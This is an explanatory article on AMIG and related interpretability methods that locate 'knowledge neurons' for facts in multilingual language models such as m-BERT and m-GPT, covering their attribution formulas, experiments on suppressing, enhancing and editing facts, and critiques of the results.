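# AMIG and degenerate knowledge neurons: locating multilingual factual knowledge in language models

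## Knowledge neurons and the method that AMIG extends

Architecture-adapted multilingual integrated gradients (AMIG) is a method for finding the neurons that a language model uses to express a given fact, such as the name of a country's capital. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presented it at the AAAI conference in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. They claimed that AMIG locates these neurons more precisely than earlier work across model designs and languages, that the model uses some neurons for the same fact in both English and Chinese, and that some neurons are "degenerate", meaning that any one of them is enough for the model to express the fact.

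Most of AMIG's techniques come from a method that Dai, Dong and colleagues developed for the English model BERT in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021 preprint, published at the ACL conference in 2022). That method relies on a particular interpretation of one component of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

### The feed-forward network as a key-value memory

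A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors in turn. Every block contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, also known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a kind of lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, the network computes

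$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th rows of two learned matrices, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. The network compares $x$ with every "key" $k_i$. The better they match, the larger $m_i$ is, and the more of the "value" $v_i$ goes into the output. Interpretability research still starts from this formula, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

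An MLP neuron is one such key-value pair. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* as one vector that detects a pattern in the input and another that writes a result back. The neuron's activation $m_i$ is a single number that sets how strongly it writes.

To learn what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer English model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampled ten neurons from each layer, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one first-layer neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers the patterns had more to do with meaning, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. The values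 were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's value promoted most matched the word that followed the neuron's most activating sentence beginning in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

The same study also found reason to be cautious about single neurons. A typical input activated hundreds of them in each layer, and in roughly two-thirds of cases or more, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. If a fact does depend on a handful of neurons, those few must affect the result even though the layer adds their contributions to those of hundreds of others.

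### Testing whether a model knows a fact

The standard test comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). It starts from a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tanzania, capital, Dodoma). A template for the relation turns the triple into a cloze query, "The capital of Tanzania is ___". The model counts as knowing the fact if it fills the blank correctly. The test suits BERT well because BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them.

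Petroni and colleagues assembled a large set of such queries, named LAMA (for "language model analysis"), partly from the public database Wikidata. They found that, for some relations, rephrasing the template makes the same model's answers better or worse. One template therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge. For the same reason, anything observed inside the model during one query may be due to the phrasing rather than the fact, a problem that Dai and colleagues had to deal with.

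### Scoring a neuron

Dai and colleagues used BERT-base, which has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They looked at the neurons at the position of the blank. For a query $x$ with correct answer $y^*$, they treated the probability of that answer as a function of one neuron's activation:

$$P_x(\hat w) = p(y^* \mid x,\; w = \hat w)$$

In words: hold neuron $w$ at some value $\hat w$, let the rest of the model run, and read off the probability of "Dodoma".

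A neuron can be important to this probability even when the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes as the activation moves slightly from its actual value, is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so it assigns the input no importance, although the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

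Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline stands for the absence of information; for an image it might be a black picture. For a function $F$, an input $z$ and a baseline $z'$, the credit that goes to component $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z) = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

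The credits of all components add up to $F(z) - F(z')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Dai and colleagues applied the idea to a neuron inside the model instead of an input, with zero as the baseline. If $\bar w$ is the neuron's actual activation, its attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

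Suppose the model gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.10 when the neuron's activation is 0, and 0.60 at its actual activation of 2. The score is then 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. If the probability rises linearly, the gradient is a constant 0.25, and 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. Otherwise the gradient varies, but the score is the same because integrating the gradient from 0 to 2 gives the total change in probability.

A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a sum over 20 steps:

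$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) \approx \frac{\bar w}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

In the example, this means taking the gradient at activations of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0, and multiplying the average gradient by 2.

### From scores to knowledge neurons

For each query, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose score exceeded 0.2 times the highest score. If the highest score for the Tanzania query is 0.50, the cut-off is 0.10, so a neuron scoring 0.12 is kept and one scoring 0.04 is dropped.

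The neurons that pass the cut-off still include false positives, such as neurons that respond to the grammar of the sentence. The refining step removes them by comparing paraphrases. "The capital of Tanzania is ___" and a differently built sentence about the same fact should share the neurons that matter for the fact, but few others. Dai and colleagues took their paraphrases from PARAREL, an expert-written collection of templates, which gave them 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with between eight and nine paraphrases per relation on average. They first kept neurons that passed the cut-off in more than 70% of a fact's paraphrases, which means at least seven out of nine. For each relation, they then raised or lowered this percentage in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

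The neurons that remain are the fact's knowledge neurons. There were 4.13 per fact on average, most of them in BERT's topmost layers. Their location is a finding, but their small number is partly a result of the tuning, which continues until the average falls within a low target range.

### What the neurons did in BERT

For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same pipeline with each neuron's activation in place of its attribution score. This selected a similar number of neurons, 3.96 per fact, but they were far less specific. Two facts from different relations shared 1.92 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 of the neurons selected using integrated gradients.

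The main test was to suppress neurons by setting their activations to zero, or enhance them by doubling their activations.

| Change in the probability of the correct answer | Suppress | Enhance |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Neurons from the comparison method | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 29.03% would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. The suppression results are weaker evidence than the enhancement results because suppression partly repeats the measurement that selected the neurons. With a zero baseline, a neuron's score on a query equals the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero, apart from the error of the 20-step sum. Enhancement is a more independent check because it pushes the activation beyond the range that the score covers.

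Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from outside the templates. They collected web passages that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, hid the object, and measured how active the fact's neurons were. The average activation was 0.485, against 0.019 for passages that mention only the subject. For Ireland and Dublin, the strongest responses came from sentences that state outright that Dublin is Ireland's capital, while the response to a sentence recommending Dublin to visitors was among the weakest.

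Dai and colleagues also edited the model's parameters in two ways. To rewrite a fact, they subtracted the old answer's vector from the value vector of each of the fact's knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they edited the same number of random neurons. In about another 14% of cases, something other than the new answer replaced the old one. To erase a whole relation, they set to zero the value vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts. For "place of birth", this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 106.6% on that relation and by 1.1% on the others. Erasing "work location" affected the other relations more, with rises of 141.2% on that relation and 10.1% on the others. They presented both studies as a proof of concept,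 and the rewriting method is no more than that, since it fails to install the new fact about two times in three.

### Later tests of the idea

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on BERT for grammar instead of facts. They found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Both were in the same top layers as the factual neurons and about as sharply localized. Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually comes before plural nouns, though grammar also allows it before singular ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns of which words occur together, and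 that the thesis that they store knowledge is "at best, an oversimplification".

This objection is stronger against the word "store" than against the procedure. The attribution score measures only whether a neuron reliably raises the probability of an answer, and a neuron can do that without containing the answer.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tested the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 prompts. Largely the same neurons scored highest whatever the fact was, and setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh interprets these neurons as routing information that attention has already retrieved. The rise is odd because setting a single neuron with a positive score to zero should lower the probability, so it presumably depends on how the 20 neurons interact or on how the ranking treats negative scores. The test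 covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the conclusion applies to BERT.

Studies of larger models differ on how localized factual recall is. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can give the answer. Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and a second set of layers could usually do the same job. Yona and colleagues, by contrast, found single neurons with a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B. For 131 of 200 well-known people and places, reversing the sign of one neuron's activation damaged recall about that subject and left other subjects almost untouched. The effect was weaker in the six other models they tried. Nearly all of the neurons they located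 were in the first six layers, far from the top layers where Dai and colleagues found theirs, but the two groups were looking for different things. Yona and colleagues varied the question and held the subject fixed, so they found neurons that identify a subject, while Dai and colleagues varied only the wording of one fact.

### The two gaps that AMIG set out to fill

Auto-encoding models such as BERT predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it, while auto-regressive models such as GPT predict the next token from the preceding ones alone. Chen and colleagues argue that existing methods for locating facts work well on one of these designs but poorly on the other. For integrated gradients, they attribute the problem to the zero baseline, which AMIG replaces with one that depends on the model's design.

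The other gap is that Dai and colleagues worked only in English. They named multilingual models as a direction for future work, and Chen and colleagues took up the suggestion with one model of each type, m-BERT and m-GPT. m-BERT is a version of BERT trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias. In *mGPT*, Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022) released m-GPT in sizes of 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. It follows the design of GPT-3 and was trained on Wikipedia and web text in 61 languages.

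The facts come from mLAMA, a translation of LAMA into 53 languages that Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) introduced in *Multilingual LAMA*. They translated the templates by machine and took the names of people and places from Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph. Coverage varies by language, and on average 43% of the triples have a translation. m-BERT's accuracy also varied, and in 32 of the 53 languages it was less than 60% of its accuracy in English on the same facts. The language of the query biased the answer. For example, when the query was in Italian, m-BERT tended to name Italy as the country of origin. Taking the most common answer across all languages raised accuracy on LAMA from 35.0% to 41.1%, so some facts were easier to retrieve from the model in a language other than English.

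Kassner and colleagues inferred that m-BERT does not store knowledge about entities in a language-independent way, which is close to the opposite of AMIG's second claim. Both could still be partly right, because m-BERT could perform poorly in Japanese or Thai and still rely on some of the same neurons for a fact it gets right in both English and Chinese.

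## Locating the neurons of one fact and checking the result

Like Dai and colleagues' method, AMIG scores a neuron by how much it adds to the probability of the correct answer. The two methods differ mainly in the activation from which the measurement starts.

### Replacing the zero baseline

A baseline of zero probably does not represent the absence of information for a neuron. Many neurons are somewhat active on almost any text. If a neuron's activation is 0.5 on sentences unrelated to Tanzania, the neuron still gets credit for that first 0.5 with a zero baseline, even though it is not a response to the fact. The neuron may also seldom have an activation of zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, warn that setting neurons to zero can put a model in a state outside its normal range. When they have a suitable pair of sentences, such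 as one beginning "The parents" and one beginning "The parent", they use the neuron's activation on the second as the baseline for the first.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended a baseline of zero for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros resembles an unimportant word. That reason applies only to the input, not to a neuron in the middle of the network.

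Chen and colleagues derive the baseline from the query itself. They adapt a method from Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, which changes one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. For each word of "The capital of Tanzania is ___", AMIG builds a copy of the query with a special token in that word's place. In m-BERT this is the mask token, which marks a hidden word during training. In m-GPT, which has no mask token, it is the token that marks the end of a text. The neuron's activation on the copy without word $i$ is the baseline $w'_i$, and the score for that word is

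$$\mathrm{Attr}_i(w) = (\bar w - w'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x\big(w'_i + \alpha(\bar w - w'_i)\big)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

With $w'_i = 0$, this is Dai and colleagues' formula. In the earlier example, the probability of "Dodoma" was 0.60 at the neuron's activation of 2 and 0.10 at zero, so the score was 0.50. Suppose the activation is 0.5 when the mask token replaces "Tanzania", and that holding the neuron at 0.5 during the original query gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.30. The score then falls to 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The other 0.20 no longer counts because it comes from activation the neuron has even without the country's name.

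The case for the mask token is fairly good. Enguehard argues that BERT learns to replace it with any word, so its vector should ideally be as close to one word as to any other. The padding token, an obvious alternative, is untrained and could be close to some words by chance. The argument does not extend to the end-of-text token used for m-GPT. In the middle of a sentence, that token carries some information because it signals that the preceding text has ended, and m-GPT was not trained to use it in place of missing words.

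### From word scores to a list of neurons

To compute the integral, Chen and colleagues replace it with a sum over $N$ steps, as Dai and colleagues did. Their printed formula is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i(w) \approx \frac{\bar w}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial P_x\big(w'_i + \tfrac{k}{N}(\bar w - w'_i)\big)}{\partial w}$$

The factor in front should be $\bar w - w'_i$, not $\bar w$. In the example, the average gradient between 0.5 and 2 is 0.20, so the correct score is 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30, while the printed formula gives 2 × 0.20 = 0.40. The error is worse for a neuron that is less active on the query than on the copy, for example with an activation of 1 and a baseline of 2, because the printed formula then reverses the sign of the score. This may be a misprint left over from the zero-baseline version, where the two factors are the same. If the experiments used the printed formula, the scores are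 not changes in probability.

AMIG then adds up the scores for all the words. Even with the right factor, this sum no longer equals any single change in probability. Suppose the neuron becomes active only when both "capital" and "Tanzania" are present. Removing either word lowers its activation to 0.5, so the same 0.30 is counted twice. If either word alone were enough to activate the neuron, removing one would change nothing, and both words would add zero to its score.

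The last step before the threshold is to divide each neuron's total by the sum of the totals in its layer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_j) = \frac{\sum_{i}\mathrm{Attr}_i(w_j)}{\sum_{j'}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Attr}_i(w_{j'})}$$

Here $j'$ runs over all neurons in the same layer, so every layer's scores now add up to 1, however much the layer matters for the fact. A neuron that scores 0.30 in a layer with a total of 0.60 ends up with 0.50. A neuron that scores 0.003 in a layer with a total of 0.004 ends up with 0.75 and outranks the first, although its effect is a hundred times smaller. Negative scores can also bring a layer's total close to zero, which inflates every score in it. Dividing by the total over the whole model would avoid the distortion between layers.

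Neurons above a threshold count as the fact's knowledge neurons. AMIG uses one query per fact and has no refining step like Dai and colleagues', so neurons that respond only to the query's wording can also pass the threshold.

### The success rate

To compare AMIG with the earlier method, Chen and colleagues suppress or enhance the neurons that each method selects. They record the average change in probability for the fact in question and for a randomly chosen fact of a different type. Their success rate is

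$$SR = \frac{\Delta P^{\text{suppress}}_{\text{target}}}{\Delta P^{\text{suppress}}_{\text{unrelated}}} + \frac{\Delta P^{\text{enhance}}_{\text{target}}}{\Delta P^{\text{enhance}}_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

If suppression changes the target fact by 20% and the unrelated fact by 10%, and enhancement changes them by 30% and 15%, then SR = 2 + 2 = 4. If all four changes were a hundred times smaller, SR would still be 4. The score therefore measures how selective an edit is but not how large its effect is. Neurons that affect both facts equally get an SR of 2.

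| | Dai and colleagues' method | AMIG | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, m-BERT | 3.944 | 4.035 | 2.3% |
| English, m-GPT | 5.207 | 5.603 | 7.6% |
| Chinese, m-BERT | 5.579 | 10.285 | 84.3% |
| Chinese, m-GPT | 5.439 | 7.859 | 44.5% |

AMIG scores higher in all four settings, but the English gains are small and are reported without a measure of uncertainty. The Chinese gains are much larger. Since the table gives only the ratios, the Chinese gains could come from a stronger effect on the Chinese facts or a weaker effect on the unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues also did not test the new baseline and the normalization separately, so either could explain the gains.

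They also excluded facts for which either change was extremely high, because they judged that the model had not mastered them, but they do not state the cut-off. Some exclusion is reasonable, because a fact that starts with almost no probability can show an enormous relative change. But a badly chosen set of neurons would also produce a large change in an unrelated fact, so the exclusion may remove some of the failures that the score is meant to count.

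A control group of random neurons would have helped in interpreting the AMIG results. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) included one in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, which used almost the same ratio on Llama 2 7B. On facts from mLAMA, random neurons scored 2.0 under enhancement and 1.0 under suppression, for a total of 3.0. Yet editing them changed whether the model answered correctly in at most 0.3% of cases. This makes an SR of 4 look less impressive, although 3.0 is not a floor for the AMIG results because the models differ.

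Chen and colleagues found the knowledge neurons mainly in the final layers of m-BERT, and in the early, middle and final layers of m-GPT. The pattern was similar in English and Chinese. They suggest that m-BERT encodes high-level features only in its last few layers, while m-GPT refines its prediction at every layer. The m-BERT result agrees with what Dai and colleagues found in BERT. The spread in m-GPT is harder to interpret, because normalizing within layers makes it easier for neurons in unimportant layers to pass the threshold.

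### Whether a fact has fixed neurons

Any method of this kind assumes that a stable set of neurons exists. Grammar experiments by Niu and colleagues provide evidence on this. They searched for the neurons behind 283 pairings of a determiner and a noun, such as "those horses", using 1,000 sentences for each. They found the plural neuron for every pairing with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that". They also measured how similar attribution scores were across prompts, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Six sets of grammatical sentences scored between 0.55 and 0.67. Six factual relations ranged more widely, from 0.26 for religion to 0.68 for the instrument a musician plays. Facts can therefore be as sharply localized as grammar, but some are much less so.

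Niu and colleagues found a second reason for doubt in the results of editing. They cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They then tested ROME (rank-one model editing), a stronger method that rewrites weights in one middle-layer feed-forward network. ROME nearly always changed the answer to the edited query, but often left answers to related queries unchanged. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit made it answer that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still answered that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist. Niu and colleagues think these failures further support their view that feed-forward networks store word patterns, not knowledge. The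 failures could also mean that the model can produce a fact through several routes and that the edit changed only one of them.

The group behind AMIG came to a related conclusion about its own premise. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, located neurons separately for each paraphrase of a fact and measured the overlap:

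$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one paraphrase}}{\text{number of neurons found for any paraphrase}}$$

Suppose three paraphrases yield the neurons {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g, h}. Only one of the eight neurons appears more than once, so the consistency score is 1/8, or 0.125. This measure is lenient because a neuron does not have to appear for every paraphrase. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. They applied this threshold to 27,610 English facts from PARAREL, using three methods to locate neurons: Dai and colleagues' method, an adaptation of Enguehard's, and AMIG.

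| Share of inconsistent facts | Dai and colleagues' method | AMIG | According to all three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 47% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 82% | 77% |

Even the facts that passed were not very consistent, with average scores under AMIG of 0.25 in GPT-2 and 0.19 in Llama 3 8B. AMIG's neurons were also no more stable across paraphrases than the older method's. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AMIG locates a fact's neurons more precisely, at least in these English models.

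Low overlap could be a measurement artifact. A method that picks neurons by a cut-off will return different sets for two paraphrases if many scores lie close to the cut-off, even when the model processes the paraphrases in the same way. All three methods rely on integrated gradients, so their agreement does not rule this out. The editing results are better evidence that the neurons differ. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons found for one query in Llama 3 8B, the erasure scored 0.30 out of 1 on paraphrases of consistent facts and only 0.04 on paraphrases of inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons of all the paraphrases together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but perplexity on ordinary text rose by 105% and locality, the share of unrelated answers left unchanged, fell from 0.90 to 0.50.

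The "query localization" hypothesis is an alternative to the assumption that each fact has fixed neurons. It proposes that the neurons for inconsistent facts belong to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which neurons become active. In a test of the second claim, suppressing the positions with the highest attention scores in the attention modules lowered both the activation of the query's own knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer. The neurons of the query's paraphrases and randomly chosen neurons changed little. This supports a role for attention in activating the neurons, though weakening the strongest attention links would probably damage the answer under most theories of recall.

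They also used the idea to choose neurons for editing. They ranked neurons by 0.7 times their average score across paraphrases minus 0.3 times the standard deviation, and kept the highest-ranked ones. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, erasing these neurons scored 0.30 on paraphrases, while locality was 0.88 and perplexity rose 9%. This is a clear improvement, and it comes from restoring a softer version of the paraphrase comparison that AMIG had left out. The edits are still unreliable, however, scoring only 0.34 on the original query.

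### What neuron-level methods can do now

Chen and colleagues argue for studying neurons because they are the most natural unit and make claims easy to test. More recent work gives stronger support for this choice. Many researchers had moved to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the output of the feed-forward network, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations in Llama 3.1 8B reduced the number of components they needed by a factor of about 100. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb while every other neuron was held at its average value.

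Neurons selected with integrated gradients did not quite match the autoencoders. Matching them required RelP, a method that replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations when it computes gradients. RelP was more accurate than integrated gradients in almost all of the settings tested and needed one backward pass through the model instead of ten. This suggests that AMIG's attribution method may be a weaker point than its focus on neurons.

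Chen, Dejl and Toni extend the search to answers longer than one word by turning each question into a multiple-choice question, so that the model has to produce only a letter. They add up the attribution scores over three prompt templates with the options in shuffled order. They reduce the scores of neurons that appear for many questions and drop those that appear for more than 30% of them. These common neurons mostly promote option letters, punctuation and words such as "and". AMIG has no such filter, but Balogh's test on GPT-2 Small suggests that it may need one, because eight neurons were each among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the 20 prompts.

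The filtered method found about 13 neurons per question for school subjects and 15 for facts from mLAMA. On the mLAMA facts, its ratio under enhancement was 41.2, compared with 6.7 for an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method. Despite this sixfold gain, the share of answers that the edit flipped, from right to wrong or the reverse, rose only from 14.3% to 16.6%. On school subjects, that share rose more, from 1.4% to 12.6%.

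The strongest single-neuron effects come from the subject-identifying neurons that Yona and colleagues call "entity cells". They found these neurons without gradients. They measured each neuron's activation relative to its average on 399 unrelated prompts, which is another way to avoid the zero baseline, and selected the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". Then they replaced the name in a question with "X" and set the selected neuron to the value it would have had with the name present, or to a multiple of it. For 109 questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among its top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron. The 63.3% figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the best multiple for each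 entity.

Even here, some entities shared a neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Japan and the Empire of Japan. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two of the models with weaker effects, only 40 of the 200 candidate neurons passed the suppression test, and only 5 of those 40 could restore knowledge of the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the selected neuron mostly stayed the same when the spelling of a name changed, and the neuron for Paris stayed the same in other languages and scripts.

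## Finding neurons shared across languages and editing facts through them

"The capital of Tanzania is ___" and its Chinese translation test the same fact. If a multilingual model stores that fact in one place, some of the same neurons should raise the probability of the answer in both languages. To find these shared neurons, AMIG locates the fact's knowledge neurons in each language separately and keeps those found in every language.

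### A threshold for each language

The threshold decides which neurons make each list, and Chen and colleagues found that attribution scores differ widely between languages. Suppose the highest score for the Tanzania fact is 0.050 in English and 0.010 in Chinese. A single threshold of 0.012 would keep no Chinese neurons, so the lists could not overlap. AMIG instead sets the threshold for language $k$ at a fraction $\tau_k$ of the highest score in that language, and then takes the intersection:

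$$T_k = \tau_k \cdot \max_w \mathrm{Attr}_k(w), \qquad \mathcal{N}_k = \{w : \mathrm{Attr}_k(w) > T_k\}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \bigcap_{k} \mathcal{N}_k$$

With a factor of 0.2 for both languages, the thresholds are 0.010 in English and 0.002 in Chinese. Three neurons might then score as follows:

| Neuron | English score | Chinese score | Passes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.004 | both |
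| B | 0.030 | 0.001 | English only |
| C | 0.004 | 0.010 | Chinese only |

Only A counts as a language-independent knowledge neuron. Lower factors lengthen both lists and so increase the overlap, even by chance. Chen and colleagues do not report the values they used.

They found the shared neurons mostly in the last one or two layers of both m-BERT and m-GPT. They attribute this to language-independent facts being high-level features, which the model can encode only near the end. The location is a little surprising, since the last layers also have to produce a word in the language of the query. A less interesting possibility is that these neurons are active for almost any query. Such neurons would pass the threshold in both languages, so intersecting the lists would not remove them, and Balogh found neurons of this general kind in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

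### Suppressing and enhancing the shared neurons

Chen and colleagues tested the shared neurons by suppressing and enhancing them. They calculated a success rate, the ratio of the effect on the target fact to the effect on an unrelated fact, and compared it with the rates for two alternatives: editing the neurons found in one language while measuring the fact in the other, and editing the neurons of both languages in turn.

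| Facts measured in | Model | Shared neurons | One language's neurons | Both languages in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | m-BERT | 2.359 | 2.139 | 3.800 |
| English | m-GPT | 2.542 | 2.400 | 4.285 |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 7.175 | 2.292 | 4.092 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 8.868 | 2.350 | 3.654 |

In Chinese, editing the shared neurons clearly works best. In English, it works only slightly better than editing one language's neurons, and editing both languages in turn outperforms it by 61% on m-BERT and 69% on m-GPT. The paper's text compares shared-neuron editing with editing in turn only for Chinese, where it suggests that multiple edits confuse the model. That explanation would have to account for why editing in turn works best in English.

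The shared neurons' English scores are also not far above 2, the score for neurons with no specific effect, so these scores are weak evidence that the neurons are specific to the fact. Their Chinese scores are much stronger evidence. The neurons found for a single language include the shared ones by construction but score only about 2.3 on Chinese facts, so the additional neurons seem to disturb unrelated facts enough to hide most of the specific effect.

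Chen and colleagues call this experiment cross-lingual knowledge editing. Their example is changing Tanzania's capital from Dar es Salaam to Dodoma and having the change appear in every language. However, the experiment only made existing answers more or less probable, and did not test whether a model could learn a new one.

### MATRICE: more phrasings and more languages

The same group tested actual replacement in November 2024 in *One Mind, Many Tongues* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper begins by criticizing AMIG for covering only English and Chinese and for using a single query per fact in each language, since rewording a query can change both the answer and the neurons located.

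They built a new dataset, RML-LAMA (rephrased multilingual LAMA), with 7,849 facts from eight relations in English, French, Chinese, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. The language model Claude 3 Opus wrote the rephrased queries, which come to about three per fact and language. Their method, MATRICE (multilingual integrated gradients with uncertainty estimation), computes AMIG's attribution score for every phrasing and combines the results as in the group's query localization study:

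$$s = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{mean} - \alpha_2 \cdot \text{standard deviation}$$

Suppose one neuron scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on three phrasings, and another scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0 and about 0.33. If both weights are 1, the first neuron's score stays at 0.5 and the second's drops to about 0.17.

MATRICE then applies the same formula across languages, instead of taking an intersection as AMIG does. This avoids a problem with intersections, which miss more shared neurons as languages are added. If a truly shared neuron had an independent 80% chance of passing the threshold in each language, it would be in the intersection of two languages 64% of the time, but in the intersection of seven only 21% of the time.

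Before this second step, the method rescales the scores to make languages comparable. The printed formula uses the minimum and maximum of a single neuron's scores across languages, which would discard the neuron's overall strength. Scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in three languages would become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so would scores of 0.008, 0.007 and 0.006. The accompanying algorithm normalizes "for each language", so Cao and colleagues probably meant to take the minimum and maximum across neurons within each language.

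Removing the paraphrases weakened the effect more than removing the new way of combining languages. With only one query per fact, suppression and enhancement had 82.5% to 86.5% of their full effect, depending on the model. With the paraphrases but AMIG's intersection for combining languages, they had 90.5% to 93.5%. This agrees with the group's query localization results.

### Erasing and replacing answers

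To erase a fact, Cao and colleagues set the value vectors of its shared neurons to zero. To replace an answer, they edited these vectors much as Dai and colleagues had done in BERT, always using the English form of the answer. They then queried the model in all seven languages. Reliability is the percentage of edited queries that get the intended answer, and generality is the same for paraphrases. The results for replacement on LLaMA3 8B were:

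| | Random neurons | AMIG | MATRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, English | 61.35 | 50.38 | 82.28 |
| Reliability, seven-language average | 46.08 | 50.29 | 71.72 |
| Generality, seven-language average | 39.30 | 46.28 | 68.49 |
| Locality, seven-language average | 7.80 | 10.55 | 11.87 |

Random neurons even beat AMIG for English replacement on all four models tested, which also included LLaMA2 7B, m-GPT and m-BERT. One likely reason is that adding an answer's vector to enough neurons promotes that answer wherever the neurons are. Another is that the random set was as large as MATRICE's and probably larger than AMIG's, because few neurons are shared by all seven languages. The difference between AMIG and MATRICE may therefore come partly from the number of neurons edited. Comparing MATRICE with random neurons is fairer because the two sets are the same size, and MATRICE's lead of almost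 26 points shows that its choice of neurons matters.

Low locality is a bigger problem. After a MATRICE edit, only about 12% of answers to unrelated queries stayed the same. Cao and colleagues explain that an edit has to change many neurons to work in several languages, and that the low threshold needed to select that many also picks up neurons that serve other facts. Locality was much higher in the group's query localization study, which erased facts only in English.

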